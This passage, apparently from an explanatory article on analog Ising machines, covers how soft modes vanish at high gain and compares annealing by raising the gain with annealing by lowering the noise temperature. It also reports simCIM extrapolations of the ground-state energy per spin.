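5. At higher gain, the soft modes vanish. Each spin behaves as if it had the energy x⁴/4 − (a + c)x²/2 − hx, where c describes how the other spins react to it and h is a random field from them. If a + c is negative, this energy has one well whose position shifts smoothly with h, and some spins lie near zero. If a + c is positive, the lowest well jumps from −√(a + c) to +√(a + c) as h changes sign, and no spin lies in between.

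After step 5, raising the gain further makes the spins larger without changing their signs, so the Ising energy stops falling. Without noise, this happens at a ≈ −0.45 in the test case. Ghimenti and colleagues also added a preferred hidden configuration to the random couplings. As the gain rose, the machine's energy fell below that of a huge number of poor local minima, and its properties stayed close to those of the best minima. Their count of the poor minima neglects some correlations, but it agreed reasonably well with small simulations.

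### Raising the gain or lowering the temperature

Real machines are noisy, so sign changes never stop completely. *Optimality and annealing path planning of dynamical analog solvers* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rate of sign changes is proportional to √T P(0), where T is the temperature of the noise and P(0) is the density of spins at zero. Spins with large x hardly respond to the others, so the remaining improvement comes from the soft spins near zero. When P(0) becomes very small, the wait for the next sign change exceeds any practical running time. Zhou and colleagues call this an effective gap.

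The usual schedule raises the gain while keeping the noise weak. At T = 0.01 the gap then opens at a ≈ 0, before the machine reaches the target energy. If the gain instead stays at a = 2 and the temperature falls slowly, P(0) remains positive until the machine reaches the target. In tests with 2,000 spins, lowering the temperature gave lower energies than raising the gain on long runs whenever the schedule ended inside the region with a gap. Otherwise the two schedules did about equally well.

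A related algorithm, simCIM, limits each spin to values between −1 and 1 and drops the x⁴ term. The number of spins near zero falls gradually and reaches zero only where the lowest energy becomes accessible. Raising the gain up to that point works as well as lowering the temperature. Using simCIM, Zhou and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many spins and obtained an energy of −0.7632 per spin, which agrees with the known value. The error of the best runs fell with the number of steps t as t^(−0.76), so halving it takes about 2.5 times as many steps.

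The response formula holds for any optimiser that slowly changes its energy landscape. As a parameter a of the energy changes, the minimum moves along each mode by an amount proportional to 1/λ, so a slowly compressed packing also rearranges along its softest modes. In the Ising machine these motions are useful because the answer depends only on the signs of the spins, and a soft mode can change many signs at once. On a fixed landscape, only the weak restoring force drives the system along a soft mode, so soft modes slow the optimiser without providing this benefit. They also slow the Ising machine, because its gain must rise more slowly than the spins relax.
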